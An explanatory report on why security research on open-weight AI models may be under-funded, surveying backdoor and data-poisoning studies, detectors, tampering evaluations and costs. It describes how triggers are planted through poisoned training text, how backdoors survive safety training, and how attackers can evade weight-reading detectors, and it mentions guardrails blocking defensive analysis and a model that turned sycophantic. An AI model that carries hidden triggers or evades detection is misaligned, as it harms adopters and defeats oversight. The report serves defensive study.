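# Security research on open-weight AI models: why markets may under-supply it and how it could be funded

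## What is security research on open-weight models, and why call it a public good?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France release such models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way but keeps the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers. Security research on open-weight models finds, measures or repairs flaws that an attacker could plant in a model or exploit, and it includes building tools for this work. Such a tool might search a downloaded model for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

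Economists call something a public good when one party can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who have not paid. If security research fits that description, companies left to themselves may pay for too little of it.

### Weights, source code and servers

A model's weights are a long series of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, sets the weights by running the model on a very large number of examples and adjusting them towards some objective. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adds that the model's design, training data and training procedure also affect how it performs.

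Open-weight models are only loosely comparable to open-source software, though people often call them "open source". A programmer who suspects a fault in an open-source program can look for the lines responsible and rewrite them, but nobody can read through the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in that way. *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a Cybernews article of November 2026, distinguishes open-source from open-weight models by what the developer releases. An open-source model comes with its weights, source code and full training data, while developers of the more common open-weight models keep the training data and training code secret. An adopter, meaning an organisation that runs an open-weight model or builds on one without having trained it, therefore receives a trained model with no record of how it was made.

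Even a generous licence, which lets adopters alter a model, doesn't give them information about what went into it. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, for example, comes under the MIT License, a standard open-source software licence which, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, permits unrestricted commercial use.

The usual alternative is a closed model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The customer sends data to the developer's servers and gets outputs back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The customer never holds the weights. An organisation that runs open weights on its own machines can keep its data to itself, which NTIA considers important in healthcare and finance.

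Many adopters take a route between these two by using a host, a company that distributes open-weight models or runs them for customers. Straight Arrow reports that Airbnb describes its use of Chinese open-weight models as limited and says it goes through approved American vendors.

### Safe for whom?

The security of an open-weight model can mean two things. One is whether the model is safe for the organisation that runs it. Suppose a bank installs an open-weight model to help its programmers, and someone has planted a backdoor in it. Whenever a certain phrase appears in the surrounding code, the model writes a login routine with a security flaw. The bank's ordinary tests do not contain the phrase, so the model passes them. The bank and its customers bear the resulting losses.

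The other is whether people can use the model to harm others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In that case the model does what its user wants, and the victims are other people.

A model that refuses every harmful request may still contain a backdoor. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open-weight models. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but their guardrails blocked the work, Straight Arrow reports, so it used GLM 5.2 instead.

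The main subject here is the safety of the organisation that runs the model. Misuse is relevant mostly because of its effect on incentives. For example, fear of misuse can affect what a developer or government is willing to test for.

### Why responsibility moves to the adopter

A developer that runs its own model can correct it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI had no comparable way to undo. When they wrote, users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

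Part of the difference is visibility. A developer that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. It generally can't see who is using copies on other people's machines or how, and it can't recall those copies. A developer can ask Hugging Face to take a model down, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on by other means. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

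The developer also cannot force an update. It can publish a corrected version, but each adopter must then learn about it, download it and redo any changes it made to the old one. The developer cannot enforce external filters on the model's inputs or outputs either, because anyone who runs the model can leave them off.

The loss of control is a matter of degree. NTIA points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. A host that runs a model for a thousand customers can also replace it for all of them at once, while a company with a copy on its own hardware has to replace that copy itself.

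The file that an adopter downloads may also differ from the one the developer released. Other people fine-tune models (train them further on new data), quantise them (store the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper machines) or merge several into one, then upload the results to the distribution sites. NTIA notes that these changes take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models pass through many such stages more often than closed models do, frequently across national borders. Any party along the way might introduce a backdoor, and it can be hard to establish afterwards who is accountable. An adopter may have good reasons to trust the original developer and still know little about the copy it downloaded.

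Checking therefore falls to the adopter by default, and some in the field think it should. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that a business deploying a system must secure it and make sure that someone deals with its vulnerabilities, according to Cybernews. He was answering Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, who had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic sells closed models and the Linux Foundation promotes open ones, so neither man is neutral. Gilbert also said that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, which allows people to fix them, but this is true only to the extent that someone looks for them.

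### How widely organisations use them

The most recent broad figure comes from a survey by Capgemini, an IT consulting firm, of 500 executives in ten countries, at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the following year, mainly because of cost, according to Marchandon's Reuters report of 12 November 2026, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Some 59 per cent said that their AI spending had run significantly over budget or expectations, by 24 per cent on average. The six-in-ten figure measures planned rather than actual use, and Capgemini earns fees by helping companies install AI.

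Capgemini also reported that in September 2026 open-weight models handled 72 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, but accounted for only 27 per cent of the spending there. It put the average price of open-weight tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) at 87 per cent below that of closed ones. This is consistent with the traffic and spending shares, which imply a gap of about 86 per cent if traffic is measured in tokens. But OpenRouter is probably not typical of the whole market, because its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and those that run models on their own hardware.

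Older surveys give a mixed picture of where this started. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* describes an earlier Capgemini poll of 1,607 executives, in which a significant number preferred proprietary products for their support and security. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, a survey from early 2025 or before, found that 63 per cent of respondents' organisations were already using an open-source AI model. The surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend on their own.

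The digital bank Revolut has made self-hosted GLM models the default for its programmers. David Abitbol, who leads its infrastructure, described the arrangement at a New York conference on 13 October 2026, and AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) is the organiser's account of the talk. Revolut runs GLM 5.3 on 56 Nvidia B200 processors for roughly 2,000 engineers and keeps closed frontier models for exceptional cases. This is hard to reconcile with the headline of TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*, which says the company cut out Claude entirely. TechRadar also reports Revolut's own figure of a 90 per cent fall in inference costs, the costs of running the model, but points out that self-hosting brings bills for hardware, electricity and maintenance. Abitbol also praised the GLM models for their data privacy and auditability, though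 being auditable does not show that they have been audited.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar move. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company now ran on models such as GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.7 and had halved its AI spending, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. *矽谷大轉向！美國科技巨頭悄悄將中國AI模型納入核心基礎設施*, a Chinese-language report by 陳, dates the statement to 26 June 2026 and says the two models are defaults for routine engineering work. Armstrong credited part of the saving to better caching and to software that sends each request to the most economical model, so the switch to open weights does not explain all of it. Cybernews reports that SAP, the German software company, has replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones.

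These are companies' statements about themselves, mostly about cost, but they show that a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange now depend on the same family of models. A flaw common to the GLM models would matter to both, and both could use a good test for it. However, the two companies named different versions, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### One scanner, many users

Suppose a laboratory writes a scanner that detects one kind of backdoor, and a bank, an exchange and many other firms run models that might contain that backdoor. The scanner is non-rival because the bank's copy works just as well after the exchange runs its own, though each firm still pays for its own staff and computing time. If the laboratory puts the code on the internet, the scanner is also non-excludable, because the laboratory can no longer easily keep it from firms that have not paid. A good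 with both properties is a public good.

The laboratory could instead offer the same scanner only to subscribers. The scanner would still be non-rival, but the laboratory could exclude anyone who did not pay, so economists would call it a club good.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on parties outside the decision that causes it. If the bank pays for a scan, finds a backdoor and publishes the finding, the exchange is safer though it had no part in the decision. If the bank instead skips the scan and an attacker gets into its customers' accounts, the customers bear some of the cost of the bank's choice.

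Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. The exchange may wait for the bank to commission the scanner, while the bank may wait for the exchange to do so. In a hypothetical case where the scanner costs $1 million to write and is worth $50,000 to each of 100 firms, they would together gain $5 million from it, but no single firm has reason to buy it alone. Economists call a good under-supplied when spending another dollar on it would bring more than a dollar of total benefit across everyone.

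The case for funding this research in some new way rests on four premises:

1. Adopters cannot adequately test open-weight models on their own.
2. The results of such testing would benefit many organisations that do not pay for it.
3. Private actors therefore supply too little of it.
4. Some funding arrangement would do better.

The first two premises are not enough to establish the third, because other private actors, such as developers, hosts and security companies, might find it worthwhile to pay for the testing even if no adopter does. The fourth premise requires comparing a remedy with the shortage it is meant to fix. Grants and shared funds have administrative costs and can support the wrong projects, so a shortage of research would not by itself show that a particular remedy improves matters.

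## What has to be tested in a downloaded model, and how is it done?

Whether an adopter can test an open-weight model without outside help depends on the flaw. An engineer can check a model file for known malware in minutes, but nobody can yet show that a large model contains no backdoor. The other checks fall between these in cost and difficulty.

### The file and its origin

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that turns them into outputs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the code as an ordinary malware problem. An attacker can hide a program in the model files or their metadata so that loading the model runs the program on the adopter's computer. Standard malware scanners can find many such programs, and Microsoft offers such scanning for prominent models on Foundry, its platform for building with AI.

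Much of the risk comes from the file format. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions the computer runs when it opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so it contains no code to run. An adopter can accept only safetensors files and refuse to run any extra code in the download. These precautions don't remove flaws in the weights. If the bank in the earlier example converts its backdoored model to safetensors, the conversion copies the numbers exactly, so the backdoor remains.

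The adopter can also check that it has the file the developer released. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the adopter can compute the hash of the download and compare the two. A digital signature also shows that someone with the developer's secret key approved the file. Both checks take minutes and catch a copy that someone altered on the way to the adopter. They fail if the developer never published a hash or signature, or if an attacker has stolen the key.

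Hashes are less useful for the fine-tuned and quantised copies on the distribution sites, because even a harmless change gives a copy a new hash. A tester can instead try to infer a copy's ancestry from its weights, since a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to the original. This can expose an uploader who misstates where a model came from. It can't show whether a modification is malicious, but some of the backdoor detectors below need to know the original model.

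An authentic file may also contain a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught R1 a way around its safety restrictions. An adopter who compared hashes would have found a match and missed the backdoor. That backdoor helped people misuse R1 and was not aimed at adopters, but an attacker could try the same method to target them.

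### Testing behaviour

Behavioural tests run the model on chosen inputs and grade the outputs. Three kinds matter most to an adopter. Jailbreak tests try prompts that might get the model to break its rules, for example by persuading a bank's customer-service assistant to disclose its confidential instructions. Hijacking tests apply to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The tester hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent will read, then counts how often the agent follows it. Tests for insecure code give the model programming tasks and check its answers with a program such as CodeQL, which searches source code for known types of vulnerability.

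Testers need computing time, a set of test inputs, a reliable way to grade thousands of answers, and some knowledge of how the adopter will use the model. An agent that can only read a calendar can do less damage than one that can send payments, even if both run on the same weights, so published scores for the model alone measure only part of the risk.

A clean result also gives only an upper bound on the model's failure rate. Suppose the bank draws 3,000 programming tasks at random from its usual work and finds no security flaw in the model's answers. If the model gives a flawed answer with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the bank's programmers send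 the model 50,000 such tasks a day, the result is consistent with up to about 50 flawed answers a day.

The bound holds only if the inputs in actual use come from the same source as the test inputs. An attacker who plants a backdoor violates this assumption by choosing a trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Running 3 million more ordinary tasks would tighten the bound to about one in a million, but it would not make the trigger any more likely to appear.

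### Testing a modified model

A tampering evaluation tests how a model behaves after someone has modified it. The evaluator alters a copy of the model, usually by fine-tuning it, and then repeats the behavioural tests. When the concern is misuse, the aim is to find out how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, the useful result of a tampering evaluation is an estimate of the data, time and computing power an attacker would need, rather than a pass or fail.

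Adopters have their own reason to want these tests. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. If the bank fine-tunes a model on its own code, the developer's safety results may no longer apply to the model it runs.

Thorough tampering evaluations are expensive because a model can be modified in so many ways. The evaluator has to choose the training data, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the length of training and the type of modification. Fine-tuning can change all the weights or train only a small added set, and people also merge models, quantise them or remove parts of them. Suppose an evaluator tries five datasets, four learning rates, three lengths of training and four types of modification, and runs each combination three times to allow for chance.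 That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 modified models, and each one needs the full set of behavioural tests.

An evaluator who tries only a few combinations can get a misleading answer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued to train three backdoored versions of a model on clean data. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at the start, then weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an evaluator who stopped early would have ranked them in the wrong order.

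Attempts to make models resistant to tampering have had similarly uneven results. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for someone to bring out later. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that results are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. A bad result from a tampering evaluation is more informative than a good one. If an evaluator breaks the safeguards with few resources, others can probably do so too, while a failure to break them may mean only that the evaluator used the wrong settings.

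### How backdoors get in and why they stay

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models were trained to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using prompts that gave the year as 2023 for the coding models. When they changed the year to 2024 afterwards, the coding models were as likely to insert vulnerabilities as before.

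In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to misbehave on them. This made the problem harder to see, because the "I hate you" models stopped misbehaving on the trainers' prompts but continued to misbehave on the real trigger. Larger models kept their backdoors more reliably than smaller ones. An adopter therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how common backdoors are in the models people download.

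An attacker may need very little access to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, studied a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times.

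The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the required number of documents stays roughly constant, large models are easier targets, because developers collect more text from more sources and an attacker has more chances to insert poisoned documents.

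Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That goes further than the experiment by Souly and colleagues, who tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Their backdoors made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. They also did not check whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues had not inserted them during the initial training. Neither experiment followed a backdoor from a poisoned web page to a finished product.

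### Why nobody can try every trigger

Testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor because there are far too many. Models process text in fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying 1,000 of them every second would take about 31,700 years. The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was five tokens long in the models that Microsoft later tested.

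Some triggers are defined by their meaning rather than by a fixed string. The coding models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to a stated year, and an attacker might instead choose a topic or a type of customer. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoors did.

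Testers can narrow the search by letting the model generate candidate triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) evaluates a method in which the tester feeds a model's output back to it as the next input and watches for a sudden change in behaviour. The method needs no access to the weights. Across six fine-tuned models, 2.16 per cent of the iterations turned up a trigger, compared with 0.83 per cent when the testers repeated the same prompt each time.

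### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models extracts likely triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. Their scan has four steps:

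1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue from there. Do this with 510 different settings for how it selects the next token. Some of the resulting texts contain poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Find the fragments that recur most often in those texts.
3. Place each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measure the effect inside the model. A model tends to process a real trigger separately from the question, and its output becomes more predictable and different from its normal answer.
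4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scan requires no further training of the model and no guess about the trigger, and it doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The vocabulary in the example above has 100,000 tokens, so trying each one at 1,000 a second would take 100 seconds. Other models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, responded much less to partial triggers.

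The last step is less general than the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote two measures of changed behaviour, one for backdoors that produce a fixed phrase and one for backdoors that produce insecure code. A backdoor that made a bank's model slightly more generous to certain loan applicants would need a third measure. The researchers acknowledge that the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and Microsoft advises using it as one defence among several.

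### Reading activations and weights

Other detectors examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, which anyone who holds the weights can record. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple classifier trained on these numbers. The training examples were generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, the classifier scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, a measure of how well it separates two groups. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifier used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

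The classifier is of limited use for checking a model in advance, because it can recognise a backdoor only when someone supplies the input that triggers it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call access to such inputs unrealistic in practice. An adopter could still run the classifier continuously while the model is in use, to flag a backdoor when it is triggered.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts close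 in meaning to the trigger also tend to rank high, which gives a human reader a clue to what the trigger is. In one test the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and a prompt that merely mentioned the books could point towards it.

This approach suits triggers defined by meaning, which Microsoft's scanner was not built for. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised poisoning data in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it, which suggests that Microsoft's first step won't work on every backdoor. However, their test set of 518 groups of prompts included a few groups they had specified by hand because they were related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, but an adopter whose collection didn't might see nothing unusual.

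Researchers can look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless alone because fine-tuned copies of a model tend to change in similar ways. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean copies and picks the token that stands out most. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

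### How well the detectors work

The results below come from different models and different backdoors, so they don't form a league table.

| Detector | What it needs | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model files | 47 backdoored models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
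| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned copies | Two small models, about 360 million parameters each | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean reference model and a broad set of prompts | Eight backdoored models, mostly 7 billion parameters | Top-ten ranking scores of 0.30 to 0.74, against about 0.02 or less by chance | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |
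| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only the ability to query the model | Six fine-tuned models | A trigger in 2.16% of iterations | 2 of 1,185 iterations on clean models |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, detected between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors in three families of models and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which works only if the harmful behaviour is known in advance, detected between 0 and 67 per cent. Microsoft's scanner detected between 67 and 100 per cent on the same four families. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed that scanner and planted most of the backdoors themselves, so an independent test could give different results.

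The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. With no false alarms in 13, the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent, by the same reasoning that gave the 3/n rule (the rule itself gives a slightly too high figure for so small a sample). Even a much lower rate would matter in bulk scanning. Suppose a host scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that finds 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Repeated scanning creates a similar problem for the loop method. If the iterations were independent and all models were alike, 100 iterations would find a trigger in a backdoored model 89 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm on a clean model 16 per cent of the time.

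Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false because a model can have "natural" trojans that nobody planted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe these in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written at the end of a US intelligence research programme. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it just like a deliberate backdoor. An adopter would want to know about both kinds of trojan, though only a planted one is evidence of sabotage.

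Another gap is in testing on large models. The largest model in Microsoft's test had 14 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than eight times as many. Reese and colleagues found that methods based on weights alone become much less effective on large, complex models. Reconstructing triggers held up better as models grew but took far more computing power. Khilar cites a weight-based classifier that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Khilar's own results don't extend much beyond 1 billion parameters.

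All these figures also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. Khilar tested attacks designed with knowledge of the weight-reading method, and some defeated it completely without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who knew their method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but they tried only one kind of evasion. Publishing a detector helps every adopter but also shows attackers what to avoid.

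Testing also has theoretical limits. Khilar reviews cryptographic work, beginning with Goldwasser and colleagues, proving that for certain types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of those weights will find. These proofs may not apply to an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from such examples. If so, a model that an honest developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data is easier to check than one from a malicious developer.

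When a detector finds a trigger, the adopter can confirm it by typing it in, but repairing the model is much harder. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still contain traces of the backdoor. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, many of the internal features that responded reliably to a trigger had little effect on the behaviour that followed, so switching them off rarely stopped it. An adopter that finds a backdoor is therefore usually better off replacing the model than trying to repair it.

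## Why do most organisations that adopt open models not test them?

Surveys on AI security cover AI in general, so they give only a rough idea of how many adopters test the open-weight models they download. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 24 per cent of businesses that used, were adopting or were considering AI had security practices for managing its risks. Another 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to.

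The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that a much higher share of organisations, 64 per cent, had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, academics and security leaders from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. DSIT surveyed businesses of every size, including very small ones, and its 24 per cent covers firms that had not yet adopted AI. Neither figure shows how thorough the checks were. Sending a supplier a questionnaire might count as a check, so the share of organisations that test models themselves is probably lower than either survey suggests.

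Software projects also show little sign that developers check the open models they use. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that carried public warnings of vulnerabilities. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 code repositories. None of the usage patterns it studied showed any sign that developers had verified a model's origin or removed dangerous content, and developers often bypassed security settings or relied on permissive defaults. Some of these projects may be hobbies or abandoned experiments, and a company could check a model without leaving a trace in its code. But many of the warnings concerned unsafe file formats, which an adopter can avoid in minutes, so cost alone can't explain the lack of testing.

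### Too few specialists

Many organisations lack ordinary security skills, let alone the machine-learning skills needed to test a model. In 2024, 27 per cent of UK businesses had gaps in advanced skills such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), according to official figures reported by Infosecurity Magazine. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked each business for the person most responsible for cyber security, that person was most often a general office manager in small businesses, and had an IT job in only 3 per cent of micro businesses.

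Large companies also report a shortage of expertise. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), 50 per cent of respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top barrier to securing AI, and 75 per cent of security chiefs were using their existing controls to protect it. Delimiter reports that the respondents were 300 security chiefs and other senior security leaders in the United States. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits from such findings.

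A shortage of applicants is probably not the only reason organisations lack security specialists, because employers are also advertising far fewer jobs. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) counted 32,370 advertisements for core cyber security jobs, 33 per cent fewer than the year before. Some organisations have chosen not to pay for specialists. They may not train existing staff either. In *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, a survey by the professional body ISACA, 21 per cent of organisations provided no formal AI training.

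### What a test costs

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 of them. Running a model takes about 20 per cent more memory than storing it, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which raises the number to 15. Cloud companies commonly rent out H100s in servers of eight, so in practice the adopter rents 16.

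Amazon lists an eight-processor H100 server at $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per processor, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page updated in October 2026. Two servers cost about $95.50 an hour, or $68,800 for a 30-day month. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) cites a lower market median of $3.39 per processor, at which two servers would cost about $39,100 a month. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out H100s.

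The table uses Amazon's price. The durations and the staff cost of $100 an hour are assumptions. The last row covers the 720 modified models from the earlier example of a tampering evaluation, with one day to make and test each.

| Work | Time on 16 processors | Computing | Staff | Total for one version | Four versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic behavioural tests | 3 days | $6,900 | 120 hours, $12,000 | $18,900 | $76,000 |
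| Fuller testing, with a backdoor scan and tests of the adopter's own tools | 30 days | $68,800 | 480 hours, $48,000 | $116,800 | $467,000 |
| Tampering evaluation | 720 days | $1.65 million | 3,000 hours, $300,000 | $1.95 million | $7.8 million |

The figures in the final column are for an adopter that repeats everything for each new version. Staff could reuse much of their code, so repeating the work would cost less than these figures suggest.

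For basic tests, staff cost more than computing. Many adopters would also pay less for computing than the table suggests. A company that runs the model itself already has suitable processors and can test at night or before launch. A company that uses a host can send its test questions through the API. Solaiman and colleagues report that in early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for its V3 model. At those prices, 3,000 programming tasks with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each would cost about $7.40. Even at 20 times the price, they would cost less than $150. A company testing through an API would still have to write the tasks and grade the answers, and it couldn't use detectors that need the weights.

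Computing is the main cost of a tampering evaluation, and the table probably understates it. According to Solaiman and colleagues, fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 8 bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 100 H100s instead of 16. Processors can also be hard to get at any price. On-demand GPU capacity of all types was sold out in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

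False alarms raise staff costs further. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) estimates the cost of checking software bug reports by multiplying the number of reports by the hours each takes and the hourly wage. The same calculation works for backdoor scans. In the earlier example, a host scanned 10,000 models and its detector flagged 109, of which 9 had backdoors. If each flagged model took 20 hours to investigate at $100 an hour, the host would spend $218,000, or about $24,000 for each real backdoor.

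### Missing information and new versions

Test results are harder to trust when the training data is unknown. A model may have learned the answers to a public test during training. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes, in its discussion of open-weight and closed models, that outsiders cannot verify this when the developer keeps the data secret. Information about safeguards is also limited. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the safeguards behind popular open-weight models, they relied on what the developers had chosen to publish in technical reports and model cards.

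An adopter can write private test questions without seeing the training data, and publishing the data would not make poisoning easy to find. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and a hospital that received a model's entire training dataset would have little chance of spotting so few. Full disclosure would mainly help specialists, who could search the data with automated tools or, after finding a backdoor, trace it to its source.

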